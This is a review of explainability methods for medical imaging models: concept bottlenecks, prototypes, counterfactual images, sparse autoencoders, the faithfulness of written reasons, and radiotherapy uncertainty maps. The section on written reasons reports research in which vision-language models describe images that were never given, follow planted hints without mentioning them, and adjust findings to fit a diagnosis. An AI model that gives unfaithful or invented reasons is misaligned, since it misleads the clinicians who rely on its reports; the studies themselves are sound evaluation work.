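Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays. The model predicted ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used them to grade osteoarthritis from 0 to 3. They trained it in three ways:

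- **Independent**: $g$ learns the findings from the X-rays, and $f$ learns the grade from the radiologists' own findings.
- **Sequential**: $g$ learns in the same way, but $f$ learns from the findings that $g$ predicts.
- **Joint**: both parts learn together, by minimising the error in the grade plus $\lambda$ times the error in the findings.

The typical error (root mean square) in the grade was 0.418 for the joint and sequential models, 0.435 for the independent model and 0.441 for an ordinary network. The bottleneck therefore did not make the grades less accurate. It also reduced the data needed, since a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of them.

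A doctor who disagrees with a predicted finding can change it and see the new grade, which no heatmap allows. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two predicted findings with the radiologists' values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This was a simulation using recorded findings, so it doesn't show how well a radiologist would do with the model in practice. For a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, correcting the findings made the grades slightly worse, because the model's "findings" no longer matched the real ones.

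Knee X-rays suit the method unusually well, because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade and had recorded them for the whole dataset. Storås and Sundgaard had less success with retinal images. Only one of their seven datasets, with 1,842 images, had both the grades and labels for all six lesions. A bottleneck trained on it correctly graded 24.8% of a test set combined from four datasets, compared with 81.2% for the ordinary network. A version with only the four most common lesions could use more datasets and reached 71.9%.

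Most of that collapse probably came from the training data. Only 101 of the 1,842 fully labelled images showed a healthy retina, compared with about two-thirds of the images in the combined data. The six-lesion model did much better on test images from its own dataset, where its accuracy was 55.0% and the ordinary network's was 66.7%. When Storås and Sundgaard averaged the accuracy over the five grades, so that rare grades counted as much as common ones, the two models scored almost the same (56.0% and 55.2%).

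Correcting the lesions helped less than it had for knees. When the researchers corrected every wrong lesion in that test set, the averaged accuracy rose to 59.0%, but plain accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.0%. The averaged accuracy reached 69.4% when they corrected lesions only in the images the model had graded wrongly, but a doctor couldn't do this without knowing in advance which grades were wrong.

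### How information leaks past the concepts

A bottleneck model's explanation is reliable only if the diagnosis depends on the listed findings. This fails when a predicted finding carries extra information, a problem known as leakage. For example, a radiologist grades joint narrowing with a whole number, say 1, but the network outputs a decimal, such as 0.9 for one patient and 1.2 for another. During joint training, the decimals can come to encode the overall severity of the disease, and $f$ can learn to use them. A user would see narrowing of about 1 for both patients and not know why the model graded them differently.

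Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed this on the same knee X-rays. They trained models with a single finding in the bottleneck and compared them with a predictor given the radiologist's true value for that finding.

| Model | Error with one finding (range over the ten findings) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
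| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true findings | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did far better with one predicted finding than the other predictor did with its true value, so it could not have been using that finding alone. Its error was also nearly as low as with all ten findings, so the single predicted number must have carried most of the network's information about severity.

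In the language of information theory, this kind of leakage means that the predicted finding $\hat C$ tells us more about the diagnosis $Y$ than the true finding $C$ does:

$$I(\hat C; Y) > I(C; Y)$$

Independent training largely prevents it, because $f$ is not trained on the predicted decimals. Another option is to round each finding to yes or no before the last step, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls an "ad-hoc" fix.

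*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having, because real lists of findings are usually incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. It proposes allowing extra information through while training the model to give the right answer when a user supplies all the true findings. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list either. That seems too pessimistic, because if the findings are rounded and $f$ receives nothing else, its prediction follows entirely from the list, even if the prediction is poor. A hospital may reasonably prefer the more accurate model, but it should not then present the list of findings as the complete reason for the diagnosis.

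Leakage is also hard to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found that one scored almost zero for leakage only because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the label from the image. Methods that need no expert concept labels are attractive in medicine, where such labels are scarce, but they may leak more. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in one such method in tests on everyday photographs.

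Even a bottleneck that doesn't leak doesn't show how the network detected each finding. Margeloiu and colleagues trained similar models on photographs of birds and computed heatmaps for the concept "wing pattern". The heatmaps, including those for the independently trained model, covered the whole bird. The researchers acknowledge that the heatmap methods may be at fault. But a network could also report bone spurs because it detected a narrowed joint, since the two often occur together.

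### Comparing the image with past cases

A prototype network classifies an image by its similarity to parts of training images. Barnett and colleagues built one for mammograms. It classifies each mass's margin as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct or spiculated, then estimates the probability of cancer from the margin scores.

The network first turns the image into a 14 × 14 grid, with 512 numbers in each cell. A prototype is also a list of 512 numbers, copied from one cell of a training image, so the software can display the patch of mammogram it came from. For each cell, the network computes the squared distance $d$ to the prototype and converts it to a similarity:

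$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, for example, a perfect match scores 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.69 and a distance of 10 scores about 0.1. For each of its 11 prototypes, the network averages the nine highest similarities in the grid. It then computes the margin scores as weighted sums of these averages. A radiologist can therefore see which past cases raised the score for "spiculated", and by how much. The explanation is intrinsic because the model computes its scores from these similarities.

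On 78 test images, the model identified the margin correctly 83% of the time (95% confidence interval 75% to 92%) and was no less accurate than an ordinary network. The task was easier than reading a mammogram because a radiologist had already marked each mass, and the researchers had excluded 620 of their 1,136 images, which showed masses with partly hidden or finely lobed margins.

The researchers first tried a standard prototype network, which had high accuracy on validation images but matched parts of the image that had nothing to do with the margin. An intrinsic explanation does not prevent shortcuts, although here it made them visible. The researchers then had a radiologist mark the relevant part of the margin on 30 images and penalised the network during training for matching anything outside the marked areas.

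The penalty moves the matches onto the lesion, but it can't guarantee that the network uses only the lesion. Each grid cell also depends on the surrounding area of the image, so a match on the margin may still reflect tissue beyond it.

In an explanation such as "similar to this case", the network's measure of similarity can also differ from the reader's. The network measures distance between lists of 512 numbers, and training has moved patches whose masses have the same label closer together. A radiologist comparing two patches may attribute their similarity to spicules when the distance is small because of brightness or breast density. Like a heatmap, the display doesn't show which property the network relied on. Barnett and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by attaching each prototype to a named margin type. Only trials can show whether clinicians make better decisions with such comparisons.

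### Altering the image until the answer changes

A counterfactual image is a version of the input changed just enough to alter the model's prediction. If the heart has to be made smaller before a classifier stops predicting an enlarged heart, the viewer learns that heart size affected the prediction. A heatmap would have shown only that the heart was an important part of the image.

The obvious approach, changing the pixels directly along the gradient, doesn't work. It usually finds tiny changes that fool the classifier but that no human can see. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, avoid this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress an image and rebuild it. The encoder turns a chest X-ray into a list of numbers $z$, and the decoder $D$ turns the list back into an X-ray. The method moves $z$ in the direction that changes the output of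 the classifier $f$, then decodes the result:

$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

Because the decoder has learned to produce X-rays, the changes tend to look like anatomy. Decoding at several values of $\lambda$ gives a short video in which the finding fades. The method works with any classifier that has gradients, without retraining it.

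Cohen and colleagues showed two radiologists, one apparently a co-author, 240 positive predictions for six findings, half of which were false positives. The radiologists saw each prediction once with three gradient-based heatmaps and once with the video, and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. With the video, their confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 points on average (p = 0.01). Their confidence in false positives, which should have fallen, rose by a statistically insignificant 0.04 (p = 0.57). The researchers say the results raise concerns about overconfidence, though they note that some of the labels may have been wrong.

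The results for some findings differed from the averages. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a shorter report on the same experiment, found that for masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. In some false positives, the classifier had mistaken a port, a device implanted under the skin, for a mass. The video showed the port shrinking, which made the error obvious. One radiologist also came to suspect that the model was detecting pneumothorax from chest tubes. But the study used only 20 correct and 20 false predictions for each finding. It also had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether either display was better than none.

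### What the generator adds or leaves out

A counterfactual image comes from two models, the classifier and the generator, and a viewer can't easily tell their contributions apart. Cohen and colleagues measured part of this effect by passing X-rays through the autoencoder without shifting anything. The predicted probability of a finding dropped by an average of 0.12 on X-rays that had it. With the classifier from the reader study, the average probability of a mass fell from 0.61 to 0.49 on X-rays labelled with one. Compression had evidently removed some of the evidence before the explanation began, and the video can't show features that the decoder can't draw.

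The generator can also make changes that don't affect the classifier's prediction. Suppose a classifier judges heart size from the outline of the heart alone, but most images of enlarged hearts in the generator's training data also showed fluid around the lungs. Moving $z$ towards a larger heart may then add fluid too, and a radiologist would conclude that the classifier uses both signs. To check, one would have to add the fluid without changing the heart and see whether the prediction changes.

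How much the autoencoder compresses the X-rays also affects the altered images. When Cohen and colleagues used light compression, the changes were spotty and didn't clearly alter the disease. With stronger compression, the heart grew and shrank smoothly, but with too much, the ribs disappeared. They chose a setting partly by looking at the results, which favours plausible videos over faithful ones.

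### Features that nobody named in advance

TCAV and bottleneck models need a person to choose the concepts. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a list of candidate concepts from a network's own activations. It compresses nothing, unlike the autoencoder in Gifsplanation. It rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero, then rebuilds the original from it:

$$z = \max(0,\ W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat x = W_2 z + b_2$$

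A common way to train it is to minimise the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries:

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The penalty favours short descriptions. Suppose an image has activations (2, 2), and the autoencoder can combine three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could use 2 units of each of the first two, for a total of 4, or 2.83 units of the third alone. The second option has the lower total, so if many images have this pattern, the autoencoder learns a separate entry for it. Researchers then look at the images with the highest values for an entry, usually called a feature, and try to name what those images have in common.

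Often they can't. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) examines MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to extract 16,384 features from the model. The language model GPT-4o described almost every feature from 50 examples, and the researchers tested how well each description predicted the feature's activity in up to 200 others. On a scale where guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect description scores 1, only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The features that GPT-4o could explain included ones for chest tubes and a calcified or winding aorta. GPT-4o saw only text, because the researchers doubted its ability to read X-rays, so some of the features it couldn't explain may represent patterns in the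 image that the reports don't mention.

Bouzid and colleagues also tested whether the features did what their names implied. They added a feature's direction to the model's activations and compared the new reports with the old ones. Unintended changes outnumbered intended ones. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed purely in the intended way. When they strengthened a feature described as immediate notification by telephone, one new report included a pneumothorax. A name that fits a feature's most active examples is therefore weak evidence about its role in the model.

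### SCALE: editing the tissue on a whole slide

*SCALE* combines learned features with altered images. It uses a sparse autoencoder trained on 141.1 million tiles from 10,484 slides, covering 32 cancer datasets. An existing encoder converted each tile to 1,536 numbers, which the autoencoder rewrote as 12,288 features. Ten tiles with the highest activation illustrate each feature, showing, for example, gland formation or keratin, a protein typical of squamous tumours.

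To explain a prediction, the method works through these steps:

1. It picks the feature that differs most between the current class and the target class in the training slides, giving more weight to tiles with high attention.
2. It selects the tiles with the highest attention on the slide in question.
3. It moves each selected tile's features towards the average of the ten example tiles.
4. An image generator draws new tissue from the modified features, working in overlapping windows so that neighbouring tiles join smoothly.
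5. The encoder and the slide model process the new tissue, and the researchers record the change in the prediction.

In tests of nine directions of change on 134 slides, the probability of the target class generally rose as more tissue was edited, but the amount needed varied greatly.

| Direction of change | Effect on the probability of the target class |
|---|---|
| Prostate, growth pattern 4 to 5 | above 0.9 after editing about 1% of tiles |
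| Colon, normal to tumour | near 1.0 after about 6% |
| Kidney, normal to tumour | near 1.0 after about 25% |
| Breast, normal to tumour | about 0.9 at 25% |
| Lung, normal to tumour | about 0.9 at 25% |
| Head and neck, HPV-positive to HPV-negative | near 1.0 at 50% |
| Head and neck, HPV-negative to HPV-positive | passes 0.5 only after 50%, about 0.7 at 100% |
| Prostate, patterns 1–3 to 4 | gradual rise |
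| Prostate, patterns 1–3 to 5 | gradual rise |

It makes sense that a little tumour is enough to change the prediction for a normal slide, since a pathologist would also diagnose cancer from a small area. The 1% figure for prostate is less surprising given that the edits start with the tiles that have the highest attention weights, which can account for much more than 1% of the slide's average. The HPV result is harder to explain, because even with every tile edited, the model's confidence that the tissue was HPV-positive was only moderate. Either the chosen feature captures only part of what the model associates with the virus, or the generator failed to draw the rest.

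Attention was a reasonable guide to which tiles to edit. In all nine directions, editing high-attention tiles shifted the prediction at least as much as editing the same number of random tiles.

Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, two per case, without knowing how each image had been made. In 55 of the 60 assessments, the pathologist rated SCALE's image more plausible than both alternatives. In 58, the pathologist thought the edited image fitted the target class better than the original did.

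The second result is good evidence that the edits produce changes pathologists recognise, such as the disordered glands of a higher-grade prostate cancer. The first result is weaker evidence because both alternatives were simplified versions of SCALE. One changed a single feature at a time, which often produced visible artefacts, and the other generated each window separately, which left seams in the tissue. Outperforming them doesn't show that the images could be mistaken for real tissue. The review also included no cases from breast, kidney or lung.

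The pathologists also could not judge whether the changes they recognised were the ones that moved the prediction. The sparse autoencoder, the generator and the slide model all use features from the same encoder. An edit pushes those features towards the target class, the generator produces a tissue image to match, and the encoder extracts features from that image for the slide model. The prediction could shift because of a faint texture that the encoder detects but a pathologist overlooks, while the visible glands contribute little. Editing the same tiles towards an unrelated feature would be a useful control.

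A successful edit also shows only that the added tissue is enough to change the model's answer. A model that relies on both tumour cells and a hospital's staining would still raise its tumour probability when someone adds tumour, so it would pass this test even though it uses staining as a shortcut.

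## Can a model's written reasons be trusted?

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, can give its reasons in ordinary sentences. These reasons may be the findings in a drafted radiology report, a rationale written after the model answers a question, or step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) written before it answers. Some models tie each step to a box on the image. *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides 12,000 expert-annotated images for training models to do this.

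### Why the text is not a record of the computation

The model converts the image into lists of numbers, which a language model takes in along with the question. The language model then writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation. For an image $x$, a question $q$, reasoning tokens $r_1, \dots, r_T$ and an answer $y$, the probability of the whole response is

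$$p(r, y \mid x, q) = \left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(r_t \mid r_{<t}, x, q)\right] p(y \mid r, x, q)$$

where $r_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $r_t$. The last factor depends on the reasoning, but also directly on the image and the question. A model could write about a shadow in the left lung and still get "pneumonia" from the word "fever" in the question. If the rationale comes after the answer, the answer can't depend on it at all.

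Training doesn't ensure that a model's written reasons match its computation either. *OpenMedReason* (2026) builds training examples by giving a model the correct answer and asking it to explain why that answer is correct, then removes claims that the image or its source doesn't support. The examples therefore teach a model to write a sound justification, however it reached the answer. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) adds a training stage that rewards the model for listing the right abnormalities. A model can get that reward for a correct list even if its account of how it produced the list is misleading.

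A model's written report can include measurements that nobody made. *MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026) describes a system in which a classifier labels a chest X-ray, Grad-CAM supplies a region for each finding, and a language model writes the report without receiving the image. One report gave a cardiothoracic ratio (the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest), although no part of the system had measured it.

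### Taking the image away

If a model's reasons come from the image, removing the image should stop it from giving them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions, such as what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray", without attaching any images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that benchmark tests commonly use, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When asked to diagnose missing scans and slides, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. A failed upload could therefore produce a convincing report of a serious illness.

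Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. A model can therefore score well and produce a good rationale without any image, at least on questions whose wording gives away the answer.

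Models may still use images when they have them. To find questions that need the image, the researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without it, which eliminated 77% of a microscopy benchmark. But each question had five options, so three models guessing independently would have eliminated about 49% by chance ($1 - 0.8^3$).

Vision-language models answer pathology questions more accurately when given the images. In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 answered 68.1% of questions correctly with the images and 46.9% without them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.0% and 53.5%, and random guessing would have scored 32.2%. Training on pathology raised accuracy but did not make models rely more on the images. Patho-R1, a pathology model, was 8.4 points more accurate than the general model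 it came from, but the images added 11.6 points to its score, compared with 12.6 for the general model.

A blank image is an unusual input, so some researchers substitute a different real image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though some of the new images may have been harder to read. Zafar, Murali and Vashist, in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose counting the cases in which a model gives the same answer with real, blank and shuffled images but still makes claims about what is visible. Those are the clearest cases of written reasons that don't explain the model's answer.

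Training can reduce ungrounded answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models on questions paired with the proper image and with three invalid ones, teaching them to decline the invalid versions. The share of ungrounded answers to invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, depending on the model. The remaining errors were concentrated on wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, a mistake hospitals can make. None involved blank images. The trained models also declined to answer some valid questions.

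### Descriptions that change to fit the diagnosis

Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, tested more recent models in November 2026. They paired 40 real chest X-rays with computer-generated photographs of the patient's skin, face or hands. In matched pairs, both images suggested the same disease. In mismatched pairs, the photograph showed something similar but harmless, such as ordinary acne instead of chickenpox. The table gives the share of mismatched photographs in which a model described a clinically significant abnormality that wasn't there.

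| Model | Photograph alone | With the mismatched X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 45% |

The increase for Gemini could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. In one case, GPT-6 Astra correctly described pale-yellow nail polish when it had only the photograph. When it also had an X-ray showing fluid around both lungs, it instead described thickened, discoloured, excessively curved nails. Those are signs of yellow nail syndrome, which would explain the fluid.

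Using one image to interpret another is often sensible, and a matched X-ray helped all three models miss fewer real abnormalities. But a doctor who reads both descriptions will treat them as independent evidence, even though the model may have adjusted one to match the other. The photographs were chosen to be confusing and another language model scored the responses, so these rates don't estimate how often this would happen in a clinic.

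### Planting a hint

Researchers can also add a misleading hint to a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. If the hint changed the answer, a faithful explanation should include it.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were given medical questions with hints towards a wrong answer. They followed the hints 74%, 80% and 85% of the time, respectively. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude did in about half of the cases. Explanations that didn't mention the hint left out what had probably decided the answer.

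Which text the user reads also matters. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that planted hints appeared far more often in the reasoning trace, which a model writes before answering, than in the response shown to the user. A hospital that displays only the final response would therefore hide some of the best clues to what went wrong. Hints that simply asserted an answer were mentioned less often than hints that supplied false evidence.

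In radiology, a hint could be a colleague's opinion or a suspected diagnosis on the referral form. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) cites a chest X-ray study that gave models hints in the form of fake radiologist opinions, leaked answers and boxes on the image. The written hints changed the models' explanations more than the visual ones did.

### Editing the reasoning

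Bhowal and colleagues themselves tested whether the answer depends on the reasoning that precedes it. Suppose a model writes that the heart appears enlarged and answers "yes" to a question about an enlarged heart. The researchers change "enlarged" to "normal in size" and have the model answer again. If it relies on its reasoning, the answer should change to "no". Their score is

$$F = \frac{\text{answers that change to what the edit implies}}{\text{edits that imply a different answer}}$$

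With the edited text in the prompt as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed 33.3% of the edits and MedGemma followed 55.9%. With the edited text in place of the model's own reasoning, they followed 73.5% and 61.6%. The second setup is closer to how these models normally work, but it requires control over the text the model continues from. Rewording the reasoning without changing any medical facts altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content.

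This is the most favourable result for written reasons, but it shows only that the answer follows the text. The text must also be based on the image, and an answer can follow invented findings as closely as real ones. When Bhowal and colleagues replaced the image with a grey rectangle and supplied the edited text as evidence, the share of answers that changed rose from 36.3% to 38.7% for LLaVA-Med and from 55.9% to 68.3% for MedGemma.

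The models were worst at following edits that swapped left and right. Even when the edited text replaced the model's own reasoning, LLaVA-Med followed only 17.2% of these edits and MedGemma 47.4%, compared with 86.0% and 74.3% for edits about whether a finding was present. The left-right figures come from just 29 and 38 questions, but a mismatch between the side in the reasoning and the side in the answer could contribute to treatment on the wrong side. Both models are small, and LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged under 11 words and often did little more than restate the answer. Larger models that write several paragraphs may behave differently.

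### Checking each finding against the image

A reader can also check whether each finding is visible where the text places it. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) presents ARIVE, a model that inspects and interprets one region of the X-ray at a time before writing the report. In one published case, a reader can trace an unsupported finding back to the step where it first appeared. This helps locate an error, but someone still has to look at the X-ray to confirm that the finding is wrong. Even a box around the correct region doesn't show that the model used that region for its diagnosis.

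For pathology, *EviPathBench* (2026) tests the basic skill this requires by giving a model a pathologist's written finding and asking which of four pieces of tissue matches it.

*RadMatch* (2026) checks drafted reports finding by finding. Its baseline is a template that lists only normal findings, so a model beats the template only by adding more correct significant findings than unsupported ones. Of 13 models for CT scans, only two beat the template on chest CT, and on only one dataset. They made 1.67 and 1.91 significant errors per report, compared with 2.11 for the template. Chest X-ray models did better. On one dataset, the best five gave the right diagnosis for 74% to 91% of the significant findings they described.

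The CT reports often omitted details or got them wrong. One of the two better models gave a size for only 13 of the 1,852 findings whose size was given in the reference reports. The other gave most sizes but got only 58% of them right. These figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity, but a doctor can act on them more easily, because a wrong finding is a reason to distrust the report regardless of what the network computed.

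### Step-by-step reasons from GPT-4

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful written reasons are. In the, study 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. A control group had no AI support. The others received one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

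Step-by-step reasons raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI support (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and by 7.2 points over the diagnosis with little or no explanation. Some of that advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it just gave a diagnosis. The researchers still found a benefit from the step-by-step format after adjusting for whether the advice was correct.

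When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasons. The paper doesn't report radiologists' accuracy on the cases GPT-4 got wrong, but with step-by-step reasons it can't have been above 69.6%. With the ranked list, they repeated GPT-4's wrong first choice 63.3% to 80.0% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians spot the model's errors, which is true compared with the ranked list. But radiologists who got little or no explanation resisted bad advice at least as well as those given step-by-step reasons, repeating the model's wrong diagnoses only 25.0% to 30.6% of the time. The step-by-step figure is also based on just four cases.

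The experiment ran in late 2025 with an old version of GPT-4, from early 2024. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but their reasons may also be more persuasive when they are wrong. GPT-4 also may not have needed the images. In Spitzer and colleagues' published example, the case description already mentions a mass behind the eye, masses in the liver and diseased vertebrae, and GPT-4's explanation largely repeats these findings.

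### When accurate reasons support a wrong answer

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) found a greater danger in written explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 AI suggestions, of which 70% were correct. The suggestions came with no explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The model, trained on sentences from real radiology reports, produced a diagnosis first and then generated text to go with it.

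Averaged over all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only the written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both.

Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. An explanation can score well even if the diagnosis is wrong, for example by accurately describing a cloudy area in the lung but attributing it to bleeding instead of infection. When wrong advice came with a better-rated written explanation, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than with no explanation. Making an explanation more factually accurate can therefore make people less likely to reject a wrong diagnosis.

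Participants nevertheless liked the written explanations best. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Adding a heatmap to the text helped most when the model gave good reasons for a right answer or poor reasons for a wrong one. In those cases, which a doctor can't identify in advance, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone.

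## What is explained in radiation therapy, and how is it checked?

In radiation therapy, a model's output often becomes part of the treatment. An oncologist outlines the tumour and the nearby organs on a scan, and a planner works out beam settings that give the tumour its prescribed dose while sparing the organs. A medical physicist checks the plan, and radiation technologists deliver it in sessions over days or weeks. Neural networks can help with every step, and an error in one step carries over to the next.

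| Step | Model's output | Main users | What they need to know | When they can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contouring | Outlines of tumour and organs | Oncologist, planner | Which parts of the outline to doubt | At once, on the scan |
| Dose prediction | Dose at every point in the body | Planner, physicist | Whether this anatomy allows a better plan | After calculating a real plan |
| Plan checking | Warning about an unusual plan | Physicist | Which setting is unusual | At once, in the plan |
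| Delivery | Warning that the delivered dose is off | Technologist, physicist | Whether the patient's position, anatomy or the machine is the cause | From images and measurements at the session |
| Outcome prediction | Probability of a side effect or relapse | Oncologist, patient | Which part of the dose raises the risk | Months or years later |

An oncologist who sees that a network's outline cuts through the bladder can redraw it without knowing why the network put it there. A forecast is much harder to correct. If a model gives a patient a 30% risk of dry mouth a year after treatment, neither developing dry mouth nor avoiding it would show that the estimate was wrong for that patient. And if the oncologist changes the plan because of the forecast, no one can observe the outcome of the original plan.

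Adoption has roughly followed this difference. *Under the hood* (Gianoli, De Bernardi and Parodi, 2024) lists contouring software from six companies. It describes one outcome model, for lung tumours, that had reached a prospective trial of personalised doses, and reports that the other models it reviewed were not yet used to choose patients' doses.

Clinicians' distrust of AI may not be the main problem, though developers often justify explanations as a cure for it. In *Accelerating Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Radiotherapy through Explainability*, Heising (2023) surveyed 206 professionals in radiotherapy and radiology. In the preliminary analysis, most seemed to trust AI highly, though they also welcomed explanations. If that holds, explanations should help these users find errors more than reassure them. Yet researchers in this field have favoured easy-to-read explanations,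 often neglected their fidelity, and seldom tested them with their intended users.

A project on errors in treatment delivery started by consulting users. Heising held separate sessions with oncologists, physicists and technologists, whose work suffers from many false alarms. Heising (2025) then reported a prototype interface designed with users, and experts received it well. Their approval suggests the display suits their work, but doesn't show that it helps them catch more errors.

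### Uncertainty maps in place of reasons

For contours, developers usually offer a map of the network's uncertainty instead of an explanation of its output. The map colours each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) by the uncertainty in whether it belongs to the organ or tumour. This could help an oncologist decide where to look first.

Wahid, Kaffey and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Uncertainty Quantification in Radiotherapy Applications*, found 56 studies of uncertainty in radiotherapy models, half of them on contouring. The most common method, used in 32% of the studies, was dropout sampling, which runs one trained network many times on the same scan and switches off a different random set of units each time. Another 16% used ensembles, which take more computation to train because they consist of several separately trained networks. Dropout sampling was still among the most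 common methods for contours in 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*.

Both methods give each voxel several probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$ instead of one. A simple measure of uncertainty is their standard deviation:

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - \bar p)^2}$$

where $\bar p$ is their average. *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (2025) used this measure for prostate cancer, with ten versions of a network trained on 434 patients. The value runs from 0, when all ten agree, to 0.5, when half give a probability of 0 and half give 1.

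The standard deviation captures only disagreement. Wahid and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from incomplete information, such as too few examples of a rare tumour, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. Two oncologists can draw slightly different outlines of the same tumour and both be right, and more training scans won't remove that difference. To separate the two kinds, researchers often use entropy, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 for a probability of 0.5 and 0 for complete certainty:

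$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Three voxels with ten probabilities each show how the measures differ.

| Ten probabilities | Standard deviation | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 0.9, five of 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Ten of 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
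| Ten of 0.95 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

A map of the standard deviation would show the second voxel as dark, even though no network clearly classified it as tumour or healthy tissue. The third voxel has fairly low uncertainty on every measure. If it is healthy tissue, all ten networks are wrong, and no uncertainty map computed from their outputs will reveal the error.

Networks trained on the same data can easily share a mistake. *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case* compared dropout sampling with an ensemble for outlining throat tumours on combined PET and CT scans. Dropout produced smoother uncertainty maps, probably because it drew 300 samples per voxel, while the ensemble drew five. The networks in general relied too heavily on the PET signal, which the paper warns could distort both the outlines and the uncertainty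 maps.

### Do the uncertain areas contain the errors?

About 60% of the studies that Wahid and colleagues reviewed aimed to detect failures using uncertainty. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* (2026) describes an ideal in which the wrong parts of a contour have high uncertainty, so clinicians can find and correct them quickly. Speed is particularly important in online adaptive radiotherapy, where the team adjusts the plan to a new scan just before the session.

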